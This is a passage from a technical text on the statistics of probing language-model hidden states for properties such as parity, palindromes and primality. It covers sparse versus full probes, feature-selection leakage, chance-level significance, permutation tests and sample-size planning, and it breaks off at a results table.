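The rules have similar scores. Ranking by coefficient size is slightly worse for a single neuron and slightly better for eight, as expected, because it takes combinations into account. The difference of class means took about 0.3 seconds per probe and optimal sparse probing took 53, so the difference of class means is a reasonable default. Eight neurons chosen at random reached 0.755, so a good top-8 score is evidence that those particular neurons matter only if it clearly beats the score of eight random ones.

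The difference of class means depends on the scale of each feature, a weakness that these averages hide. With 200 training examples, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 will typically show a difference of about 14 between the classes by chance. It would outrank a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a real difference of 2. Hidden states contain values of very different sizes. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied, because a few coordinates take extremely large values. Dividing each difference by its standard error, which gives the two-sample t-statistic, removes this dependence on scale.

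### Why the full probe can do worse

A full probe can match any top-k probe by giving the other features a weight of zero, so the best possible full probe is at least as accurate as the best possible top-k probe. A fitted full probe can still be less accurate than a fitted top-k probe, because every weight is estimated from a limited number of examples and each useless feature adds a small random error.

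A simple model shows how large the total error can become. It has d independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1 within each class. The class means differ by a vector α of length D, and there are m training examples, half of them positive. A mean-difference probe uses the estimated difference of the class means, α̂, as its weights and puts its threshold halfway between the two estimated means. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights behaves almost identically.

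Each class mean is an average of m/2 examples, so its error has a variance of 2/m in every feature. The difference between the two means has an error variance of 4/m in every feature. Over all d features, these errors raise the squared length of the weight vector from D² to about D² + 4d/m.

Now take a new positive example. It lies on average α/2 away from the midpoint between the classes, so its average score is α̂·α/2. The errors in α̂ are as likely to raise this product as to lower it, which leaves about D²/2. Around that average, the scores of different examples vary with a standard deviation equal to the length of the weight vector, √(D² + 4d/m). The probe is right whenever the score is positive. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, this gives

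accuracy ≈ Φ( (D²/2) / √(D² + 4d/m) ).

Negative examples give the same result by symmetry. With unlimited training data, the term 4d/m goes to zero and the accuracy is Φ(D/2), the best any classifier could do on such data.

With d = 2,048 features, m = 200 training examples and D = 2.26, the best possible accuracy is Φ(1.13), or 87 percent. For the full probe, D²/2 is 2.55 and 4d/m is 41, so its accuracy is about Φ(2.55/6.79) = Φ(0.38), or 65 percent. Most of the weight vector's length is estimation error. The result depends on α only through its length, so it is the same whether the whole difference is in one feature or spread equally over all 2,048.

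The accuracy of a top-1 probe depends heavily on whether one feature carries the difference between the classes or all features share it. If one feature carries it, that feature's class means are 2.26 apart. The class means of the other 2,047 features differ only by chance, typically by 0.14 and at most by about 0.5, so the ranking finds the right feature almost every time and the probe scores 87 percent. If all features share the difference equally, each has class means only 0.05 apart. The top-ranked feature then ranks first mostly by chance, and it gives 51 percent even with a perfectly placed threshold. Sixteen such features with perfect weights would give 54 percent.

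The next table gives approximate accuracies for these and some weaker differences, all with 2,048 features and 200 training examples.

| Difference between the classes | Best possible | Top-1 probe | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2.26, in one feature | 87% | 87% | 65% |
| D = 2.26, shared equally | 87% | 51% | 65% |
| D = 1, in one feature | 69% | 69% | 53% |
| D = 1, shared equally | 69% | 50% | 53% |
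| D = 0.3, in one feature | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A full probe may thus score 53 percent on hidden states where a probe on one coordinate alone would score 69 percent. More training data closes the gap slowly. For D = 2.26, the full probe reaches 80 percent with 2,000 training examples and 86 percent with 20,000. For D = 1, it reaches 59 and 66 percent. There may not be enough short strings to provide that many examples. The 8-bit strings in the earlier example leave only 205 for training, so with 512 coordinates and D = 2.26, a full probe would score about 74 percent instead of 87.

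Adding features to a top-k probe gradually makes it more like the full probe. When one feature carries the whole difference of 2.26, a mean-difference probe scores about 82 percent with the 16 highest-ranked features and 72 percent with 128. The extra features lower accuracy more than randomly chosen ones would, because the ranking selects those with the largest chance differences.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved the general result behind this example. They studied tumour diagnosis from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients, where useless features greatly outnumber training examples. They showed that a classifier that uses all features can be no better than random guessing, even when the two classes are perfectly separable in principle. Accuracy depends roughly on the squared difference between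 the classes divided by the square root of the number of features. If the squared difference does not grow fast enough to match as features are added, accuracy falls to 50 percent. For equal class sizes and independent unit-variance features, their formula is the one derived above.

Fan and Fan simulated 4,500 features, of which about 90 carried any signal, with 30 training examples per class. They ranked the features by t-statistic, and the classifier's error was 1.3 percent with the best number of features and 25.2 percent with all 4,500. When they weakened the signal or added more useless features, the error with all features approached 50 percent. On data from leukaemia patients, their method chose 11 of 7,129 genes and misclassified one of 34 test samples.

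Hidden states differ from this model in ways that can help a full probe. Their coordinates are correlated, and when most of the variance lies in a few directions, far fewer than d directions may add serious noise. A logistic regression can also use the correlations to cancel noise that features share, as in the example of A − B, while a mean-difference probe ignores them. The formula is best used to check whether a training set is large enough to make a low score informative. It does not predict how accurate a probe will be on a particular language model.

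### The choice of coordinates

In the table above, a difference of 2.26 in one feature and the same difference shared among 2,048 features differ only by a rotation of the coordinate axes. Rotating from the first to the second does not change the full probe's score, but it lowers the top-1 probe's from 87 percent to 51. The number of features a probe needs therefore depends on the chosen coordinates as well as on the model.

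This matters because the axes of the hidden state are largely arbitrary. If they were rotated and the model's weights adjusted to match, the model would compute the same outputs. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that, apart from quirks of the training algorithm, there is no reason to expect a property to line up with a few coordinates of the hidden state. They therefore probed the values inside the MLPs, and they use the word "neuron" only for these. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of these values separately, and rotating them first would change the result, so there is reason to expect useful quantities to be kept on separate neurons. In tests on two-word expressions such as "social security", the 50 best single neurons in a layer predicted the expression better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, chosen from as many mixtures as the layer has neurons.

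Work on circuits supports the same conclusion. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that nearly reproduces some behaviour when the experimenter holds all other parts at their average values. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". Circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, although that output is a weighted sum of the same neurons. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough for near-perfect results. The study used no probes and concerns what the model uses for grammar, but it shows that an experimenter who ranks the wrong coordinates can need many more of them.

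A low score for a top-k probe on raw hidden-state coordinates is weak evidence about how the model stores a property. The same probe on MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features is a fairer test.

### Autoencoder features and neurons compared

If each sparse autoencoder feature corresponds to a single concept, a top-k probe on those features should need only a few weights and could learn them from little data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and fake news. One is named "prime-factors", but it tests whether a text contains that phrase. None of the 113 tasks concerns bit-string parity, palindromes or primality.

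For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token in layer 20 and passed it through autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features. They ranked the features by the difference of class means on the training examples, kept 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared this with probes trained directly on the hidden state, including an ordinary logistic regression on all coordinates. All the probes had at most 1,024 training examples. They measured performance by AUROC, which does not depend on a probe's classification threshold.

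To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data held out from training. Adding the autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, and the practitioner would have chosen one of them for only 14 of the 113 tasks. In a direct comparison, the autoencoder probes beat the other methods on 2.2 percent of the data sets.

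They then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a probe with few weights. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or gave some examples the wrong label. On average, none of these changes gave the autoencoder probes an advantage, even though Fan and Fan describe how noise from thousands of useless features can hurt a full probe. One reason may be that many of these tasks are easy for a full probe. An ordinary logistic regression had an AUROC of 1.00 for recognising the phrase "living room", but only 0.70 for judging true-or-false questions about everyday knowledge. An autoencoder also discards part of the hidden state, so selection among its features starts with less information than the full probe.

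Some individual features gave impressive but narrow results. One autoencoder feature recognised "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. A top-1 probe for an algorithmic property needs a similar check, for example on strings longer than those in the training set.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran top-1 probes on the same 113 tasks in eight Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Neurons had the higher average AUROC in every model. The difference was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) and largest in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780). Raw neurons are therefore a serious alternative to a learned dictionary, and they require no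 extra training.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron can pass such a test without representing the property in any ordinary sense. They collected 1,500 common word pairs and trained probes to distinguish texts ending in the pair from texts whose last two words matched it in only one position. Probes on neurons reached an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the pair in close to 0 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for transcoder features. The neurons responded to many unrelated things and happened to separate the examples in the test. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same with neurons that almost perfectly picked out "social security" and similar expressions.

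The features that a ranking selects may not exist in another autoencoder trained on the same model. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of autoencoders for GPT-2 by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an autoencoder that differed only in its random starting weights, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. A probe ranks features differently, and the large-variance direction described earlier caused most of the instability. Still, a researcher who reports that "feature 4,071 encodes parity" should train a second autoencoder and check whether the feature appears again.

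### Reading the two scores together

High scores from both probes mean that a few features are enough to predict the label on this data set. The next step is to find out what those features respond to. When Kantamneni and colleagues probed for the difference between human writing and ChatGPT text, a single autoencoder feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. For palindromes, a feature that only compares the number of ones in the two halves could produce an equally misleading score.

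When only the full probe scores high, this suggests that the model spreads the information over many of the chosen coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern when they probed for false statements. Probes on a few neurons did poorly, but the score rose to 90 percent with about 1,024 neurons. They thought the probe had picked up a general sign that an ending was unexpected, rather than a feature for falsehood.

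The same pattern can arise when the model has no feature for the property, only features that a linear probe can combine to predict it. The features described earlier for "at least t ones" and for divisibility by small primes can be combined in this way for parity and primality respectively. With enough training data, accuracy would then rise step by step as k grew. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against k, and looking at which features enter at each step, is therefore more informative than reporting a single value.

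When the top-k probe does well and the full probe does not, the full probe has not learned weights it could in principle have learned. The usual cause is too little training data, as in the example with 65 and 87 percent. The gap should then shrink as the researcher adds examples or strengthens the penalty on large weights. If the gap doesn't shrink, the top-k score may be wrong because of a mistake in selecting the features, which the last part of this section describes.

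Two scores near 50 percent do not show whether the model stores the property in few features or many. In the table of accuracies, a top-1 probe at 50 percent and a full probe between 50 and 53 percent could come from a moderate difference shared by all features, a weak difference in one feature, or no difference at all. With a small test set, the researcher also could not tell 50 from 53 percent. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from such a pair of scores that the property is "distributed" because selection did not help, or that four features are "as good as" the full set because their scores agree.

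For parity, the two classes have equal means in the raw input and may have them in the hidden states as well. When the means are equal, the ranking by mean difference contains only noise, and the top-k probe uses k arbitrary features. These features will still look informative, because the highest-ranked of 2,048 useless features will typically classify about 60 percent of 200 training examples correctly. One check is to rank the features separately on two halves of the training data. If both rankings are noise, their top-16 lists will share one-eighth of a feature on average, so even three or four shared features would suggest a real difference, provided that the features are not strongly correlated with one another.

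### Selecting features on the test data

The most damaging mistake in this kind of experiment is to rank the features on the whole data set before splitting it into training and test examples. The test labels then affect which features the probe uses. This is easy to miss because the final probe never trains on the test examples.

Suppose that 2,048 independent features contain no information about the label, and that a researcher has 200 training examples and 50 test examples. If the researcher ranks the features using only the training examples, every probe scores 50 percent on average. If the ranking uses all 250 examples, the expected test accuracy is roughly 58 percent for a top-1 probe, 75 percent for a top-16 probe and 90 percent for a top-128 probe. A feature reaches the top of the combined ranking when its chance difference between the labels has the same sign in the training and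 test examples, which makes it appear to generalise.

The full probe involves no selection, so it stays at 50 percent. This kind of leakage therefore produces the pattern that a researcher looking for a compact representation hopes to see, in which a few features do very well and the full set fails. Anyone who finds that pattern should check that the test data was set aside before the features were ranked. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the researcher has to repeat the ranking each time without the held-out part.

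Milder forms of selection on test data are common in published work. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked features on training data only, and they warn that choosing the best of many autoencoders by test score could make autoencoders look better than they are. They also acknowledge a slight leak in their own work, because they used average test scores to decide which values of k and which autoencoders to study. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its test score, and Gurnee and colleagues reported the highest F1 scores across layers on held-out data.

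Picking the best layer this way raises all the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 0.780 and 0.851 when both methods had the same choice of layers. It could much more easily explain a parity probe's accuracy of 52 percent, since the best of 24 layers will usually score above 50 percent even if none of them contains anything a linear classifier can use. Choosing the layer, k and the penalty strength on validation data, then using the test set once to score the resulting probe, avoids this problem.

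## How far from 50 percent a score must be

A probe that guesses at random rarely scores exactly 50 percent on a finite test set. On 100 test strings, about one such probe in 30 scores below 40 percent or above 60. A researcher therefore needs to know how far chance can move a score before interpreting a result of 52 percent. A score of 50 percent is also hard to interpret, because an insensitive experiment gives that score whether or not a linear classifier could find the property.

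### The sampling error of one score

Suppose a probe classifies a share p of all possible strings correctly, and a researcher tests it on N independent strings. The standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is very close to 0.5/√N when p is near one half. About 95 percent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p.

| Test strings | Standard error | 95% interval for a score of 52% | Score that guessing exceeds 5% of the time |
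|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 42.2 to 61.8% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 48.9 to 55.1% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0 to 53.0% | 50.8% |

A score of 52 percent is therefore compatible with guessing on 1,000 strings but not on 10,000.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they began training classifiers to tell from a brain recording what a person was seeing or doing. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) trained such classifiers on random noise with arbitrary labels. With fewer than 100 samples, some scored 70 percent. A table in the paper lists the score that a two-class classifier must exceed to be significant at the 5 percent level. This threshold falls from 70 percent for 20 samples to 53.6 percent for 500.

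Brain recordings are expensive, so small samples are hard to avoid. With bit strings, a program can generate 10,000 more in a moment, and the only other step is running the model on them. This doesn't work for short strings. The 51 test strings in the earlier 8-bit example give a standard error of 7 points, and we can't reduce it by adding new strings because no more 8-bit strings exist.

The interval describes one trained probe and does not bound the accuracy of the best linear probe that the hidden states allow. In the earlier calculation with 2,048 coordinates and 200 training examples, a full probe scored 53 percent where the best possible probe would score 69. Testing on a million strings would measure the 53 percent precisely but would not show that 69 was possible. Accuracy can also vary between training runs. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, found that the same kind of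 classifier differed in accuracy by as much as 8 percent between runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions. A logistic regression trained to convergence does not depend on its starting weights, but it still depends on the training sample, so the fit is worth repeating on several independent samples.

Cross-validation makes the error harder to estimate, because the training sets of different folds overlap. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found that about one cross-validated accuracy in ten on brain images was at least 10 points away from the classifier's true accuracy. With a separate test set of 100 independent samples, about one accuracy in ten would be at least 7 points away. In his simulations, error bars based on the spread between folds were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

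Splitting the same data again does not produce new evidence either. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes for demographic bias in language models and average their scores over five random splits. When they treated the splits as independent experiments, their test gave false positives on 22 to 37 percent of data sets that contained only noise, instead of the intended 5 percent. Even after they corrected this, the spread of cross-validated scores on noise was 1.2 to 1.3 times what the standard formula predicts. For parity of long strings, a fresh test set avoids both problems.

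### The best of many scores

Researchers often probe every layer and report the highest score. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contains anything a linear classifier can use, and the 32 probes' scores on 1,000 strings vary independently around 50 percent by chance. The largest of 32 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about 50 + 2.07 × 1.58 = 53.3 percent. The chance that at least one layer passes the 52.6 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95^32, or 81 percent.

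The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 32 layers, each test must be significant at the 0.05/32 = 0.0016 level, which raises the threshold from 52.6 to 54.7 percent. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a brain-decoding study with 300 trials, applied the same correction to 14 tests, and its threshold rose from about 56 to about 58 percent.

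In a real model, the scores of probes on different layers are correlated, because each layer adds to the same running total and the researcher tests all the probes on the same strings. If two guessing probes give the same answer on a share a of the test strings, the correlation between their scores is 2a − 1. If every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When the probes agree on 75 percent of strings, ρ is 0.5 and the best of 32 will average 52.3 percent. At 95 percent agreement it will average 51.0 percent. Neighbouring layers usually agree more than distant ones, so a single ρ is only a rough guide. The Bonferroni correction ignores the correlation, so it is stricter than necessary.

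Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the inflation on real hidden states. They probed 12 layers in each of 16 language models for properties such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. They split the examples into three folds, chose the layer for each fold by its accuracy on the other folds, and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the best layer overall. The best layer's accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher. In the worst case, where twelve probes guess independently on 800 yes-or-no examples, the best would score about 2.9 points above 50 percent. The inflation on real models was smaller, but 1.9 points is enough to raise a parity score from 50 percent to about 52.

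The position of the best layer can be equally unreliable. For one of the five properties in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the layers with accuracy within one standard deviation of the peak covered nearly the whole network, so the paper makes no claim about the depth at which that property is easiest to read.

Besides different layers, a researcher may try two token positions, several penalties and several values of k, and each combination is another chance to score well. Varoquaux ran almost 50 common analysis pipelines on brain data after reversing the labels in half the sessions, so that no pipeline should have done better than chance. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44 to 52 percent. With only four sessions, the best pipeline reached 71 percent.

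The best-known warning about uncorrected tests comes from 2009, when Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The paper tests many directions in every layer for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some pass the 5 percent significance threshold. It notes that an ordinary correction for multiple tests should remove them.

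Choosing the layer on validation data removes this inflation, as does fixing one layer and one token position before seeing any scores. For parity, the last position is an obvious choice, but there is no theory for picking the layer.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test finds out how well the whole procedure scores when the labels mean nothing. It works as follows.

1. Run the complete analysis with the true labels and record the headline result, such as the best test accuracy over all layers.
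2. Shuffle the labels randomly among the strings.
3. Run the complete analysis again, including any ranking of features and choice of layer, and record the same kind of result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count how many shuffled runs did at least as well as the true labels. If the count is b, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

If 12 of the 999 runs with shuffled labels score at least as high as the run with the true labels, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The 1 added to each count includes the true labelling among the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. With only 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

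Each shuffled run picks its own best layer, so the comparison accounts for the luck involved in picking the best of several layers. It also accounts for the correlation between layers, with no need to estimate it. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a study of how people perceive scenes, compared its results with the maximum accuracy across all tests in each of 1,000 shuffles. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied a permutation test to a language model, with 100 prompts about conflicting values and 8,192 coordinates per hidden state. It reran the full fitting procedure on 200 shuffles for each layer. Separate tests for each layer show whether a given layer beats chance, but a claim about the best layer still needs a correction for choosing among them.

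The model has to process the strings only once, because shuffling the labels does not change the hidden states. Most of the computation goes into fitting the probes, since 999 shuffles of 32 layers require about 32,000 fits. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a shortcut that works for probes that use least-squares regression but not for those that use logistic regression. A least-squares probe's predictions on held-out examples are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can compute the matrix once and multiply it by each shuffled set of labels. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers then take seconds on a laptop.

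A small p-value means that the labels are related to the hidden states, but not that training created the relation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted sentiment better than chance. A permutation test therefore cannot replace the comparison with an untrained copy of the model.

### Scores below 50 percent

Half of all guessing probes score below 50 percent, and the lowest score among 32 independent such probes, each tested on 1,000 strings, averages 46.7 percent. A single low score therefore needs no special explanation. If scores stay below 50 percent when the researcher repeats the experiment, the usual cause is how the data were divided.

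A probe can score below 50 percent because the class proportions differ between the training and test sets. Of the 256 8-bit strings, 128 have odd parity. If a random split puts 105 odd and 100 even strings in the training set, the test set contains 23 odd and 28 even ones. A probe that learns only that odd strings are more common will answer "odd" every time and score 45 percent. The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each example in turn forms the test set. Removing one example from a balanced set leaves its class in the minority, so a classifier that always gives the more common answer in the training set scores 0 percent.

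Classes that are unequal in the whole data set cause a different mistake. With 58 examples of one class and 42 of the other, a probe that scores 55 percent is above 50 percent but worse than always naming the larger class, which scores 58 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, gives any constant answer a score of 50 percent.

Even with equal class sizes, accuracy can fall far below 50 percent if splitting the data upsets some other balance in it. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) give a small example from brain imaging in *The Same Analysis Approach*. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition, so the averages for A and B are equal, as intended. But if the classifier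 trains on three runs and the held-out run has A first, then B came first in two of the three training runs. The classifier learns to label 10 as B and 20 as A, and gets both held-out trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0 percent.

Palindrome data can have the same flaw. If the data set contains a palindrome and a copy of it with one flipped bit, the two strings may have very similar hidden states but opposite labels. When one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe tends to give the test string the training string's label, which is wrong. Putting both strings in the training set or both in the test set prevents this.

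For parity, the extreme result occurs on the raw bits. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020) trained standard classifiers on all 256 8-bit strings, labelled by parity. Naive Bayes, which weighs each bit separately by how often it occurs in each class, scored 0 percent with leave-one-out cross-validation. A support vector machine never exceeded 50 percent with any number of folds they tried.

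The score of zero is the extreme case of the reversal seen with raw bits from complete sets of short strings. If the held-out string is odd and has a 1 in the third position, 63 of the remaining 127 odd strings have a 1 there, compared with 64 of the 128 even ones, so a 1 in that position is slightly more common among even strings. The same is true of the values of the string's other seven bits, so all eight favour the wrong class.

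Roadknight and colleagues point out that reversing the classifier's answers would give 100 percent, but that would be a poor reason to credit a language model with computing parity. The reversed rule works because the training strings determine which string is missing from a complete, balanced set, and it would be useless on strings outside that set. If a probe on hidden states scores 35 percent on 8-bit strings, the hidden states may just resemble the raw bits.

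### Whether the experiment could have found the property

A score near 50 percent is evidence against a readable property only if the experiment would probably have given a higher score with the property present. The researcher must therefore choose the smallest interesting effect before looking at the scores. When primes and composites have the same possible last digits, a feature for divisibility by 3 would give 67 percent, so 67 percent is a natural target. Parity has no such intermediate feature. A researcher might choose 55 percent, which a probe would score if it read parity correctly from a tenth of the strings and guessed on the rest.

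The next table gives the number of test strings needed to detect a probe of a given true accuracy 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The numbers are calculated from the standard error, and the right-hand column applies the Bonferroni correction for 32 layers.

| True accuracy of the probe | Test strings, one planned probe | Test strings, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 50 | 120 |
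| 60% | 150 | 360 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,440 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 9,000 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 36,000 |

A large test set helps detect what the probe has learned, but it cannot show that the probe had enough training data to learn anything, or that the code reads the right token position. Checking those two things requires a case with a known answer.

A positive control is a property that the hidden states certainly contain in linear form, probed with the same strings, layer, position and number of examples as the property under study. In the parity experiment, it could be the third bit of the string, read at the last position. If the probe fails on that bit too, its failure on parity is weak evidence about the model. But a single bit may be much easier to read than parity, so success with it mostly shows that the code works. A more demanding control is a model in which parity is linearly readable. *Refit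 the Probe* (2026) reports linear-probe accuracies of 99.97 to 100 percent for parity in models trained on that task, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent. A researcher whose probe scores near 50 percent on such a model should suspect a fault in the set-up.

Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the unchanged analysis on other known quantities. In their four-run example, replacing the brain data with the condition itself gave 100 percent, which showed that the analysis could detect an effect. Replacing the data with the trial order gave 0 percent, which revealed the cause of the strange result. A t-test on the trial order would have missed the problem, which came from combining the design with cross-validation. For a palindrome probe, useful replacements include the label, the number of ones and random vectors.

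A planted signal can show how weak a signal the analysis can detect, because the researcher chooses its strength. The researcher can label the strings by coin toss and change the hidden state of every positive example from h to h + Dsu, where u is a unit vector, s is the standard deviation of the hidden states along u, and D is the strength. If the values along u are roughly normal, the best classifier along u would score Φ(D/2), or 69 percent for D = 1. The researcher then runs the whole analysis for several values of D, repeats it with new coin tosses, and records the smallest D at which the analysis detects the signal at least 80 percent of the time.

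The full probe that scored 53 percent in the earlier calculation had a signal of this strength, D = 1. On 1,000 test strings, such a probe exceeds the 52.6 percent threshold only about 60 percent of the time. A null result would therefore be weak evidence, because about four runs in ten would miss a signal that could support 69 percent accuracy. With 20,000 training examples, the score rises to about 66 percent, and the experiment would almost never miss the signal.

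A top-k probe's score depends on the choice of coordinates, so the researcher should plant the signal once in a single coordinate and once in a random direction. Because the planted signal is linear, this check measures sensitivity only to properties that a linear classifier can read.

### How many examples probing needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how much data it takes to tell two probes apart. They compared probes on the same test items with McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If one probe alone is right on n₁ items and the other alone on n₂, the statistic is

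χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose a probe on hidden states and its input baseline disagree on 100 of 1,000 strings, and the probe is right on 60 of those. Its accuracy is 2 points higher and χ² is 4, which is just significant. If the two scores came from separate test sets of 1,000 strings, a difference of 2 points would be less than one standard error.

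Zhu and colleagues aimed to detect a difference at least 80 percent of the time. In one experiment, they added random noise to sentence vectors built from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and checked how many test items they needed to detect that a probe for the tense of a sentence had become worse. A test set of 1,024 items was enough when the noise had a variance of 0.1, but they needed up to 16,384 items when the variance was 0.03.

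The number of test items needed to compare models varied just as much. On the tense task, 1,024 test items were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, whose accuracies differed by about 3 points, but 4,096 were enough. Detecting a difference of about 13 points between BERT and a copy damaged by training on scrambled text took only 256. In every case the training set was four times as large as the test set.

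Zhu and colleagues' formula for planning a study is less useful than these measurements. It uses the difference seen in a pilot study and a theoretical bound to recommend a number of training examples. For BERT against GloVe, the recommendation ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the pilot, although about 16,000 had been enough in practice. On a word-order task, even 16,384 test items were not enough to separate a linear probe from a small neural network. They concluded that the comparison had "collapsed", meaning that there was no difference to find, but the result is equally consistent with a difference too small for the test to detect.

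Hai and Li extended this kind of planning to a single probe compared with chance. In their model, only a fraction α of the texts carry any sign of the property, and among those texts the two classes lie s standard deviations apart. For weak signals, the number of test examples needed is approximately

(2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (sα))²,

where z₁ + z₂ is about 2.5 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. With s = 1, about 30 test examples are enough if every text carries the sign, but about 2,700 are necessary if only one in ten does. A language model that tracked parity only for strings with very few ones would create the same difficulty. The formula also assumes that the probe has already found the best direction, so a real probe needs more data. When a test is too small by this standard, Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result as "underpowered" and not as "unbiased".

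Accuracy requires more data partly because it records only which side of the boundary each example falls on. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared it with Hotelling's T², which directly tests whether two classes have different means. Using earlier theoretical results, they calculated that a linear classifier trained on half the data and tested on the other half needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as T² to be equally sensitive. The calculation applies to large samples, but in their simulations with 40 samples and 23 features, tests of the means also detected more differences than accuracy did. A researcher with more coordinates than examples needs a version of the test designed for high dimensions.

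Logistic probes depend on a difference between the class means, so a test of the means suits them particularly well. If a sensitive test finds no difference between the mean hidden states of odd and even strings, more training data will not help a logistic probe much.

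## The fine-tuning table: top 2, 4 and 8 layers against the full model

The closest published scores to a probe comparison for parity, palindromes and primality come from fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models on 200 labelled strings per task and tested them on 10,000 others. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, has an appendix table with rows for the top 2, top 4 and top 8 layers and the full model. The rows differ in how many layers training could change, and none gives results for a probe on a frozen model. The paper's own method, called LLM-ERM in the first version and LLM-PV in the version published at ICML 2026, instead uses a language model to write candidate programs.

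### The set-up

The three models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. Each had a new yes-or-no classifier at the final position, trained together with the chosen layers. "Top 8" covers half of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, but less than a third of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28.

The rows do differ in how well the models fitted their 200 training strings. The models fitted all of them when every layer was trainable, but sometimes only part of them when training was limited to the top layers. This is slightly surprising, because all three models have 2,048 coordinates per hidden state, so the new classifier alone could have fitted 200 strings with any labels. Where it did not, training probably stopped too early or took steps of the wrong size, so an incomplete fit is weak evidence about what the top layers can compute.

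### Parity scores and the best of many

The first version's table has 60 scores for full parity (the parity of all the bits in the string), one for each combination of three models, four choices of trainable layers and five string lengths from 20 to 100 bits. The scores range from 48.8 to 51.2 percent. With 10,000 test strings, the standard error of each score is 0.5 points, so 60 classifiers guessing independently would on average span the same range.

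The order of the rows therefore means nothing for this task. If top-2 tuning beats full fine-tuning by half a point in some column, a second set of test strings could easily reverse the result. Averaging each row's 15 full-parity scores helps only a little, because the averages of two rows of pure guesses would still typically differ by about 0.2 points. The similar scores are not evidence that two layers contain as much information about parity as the whole model.

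The revised paper condenses the results to the highest test score for each task and length, taken across models, layer choices and training settings.

| Task | 20 symbols | 25 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
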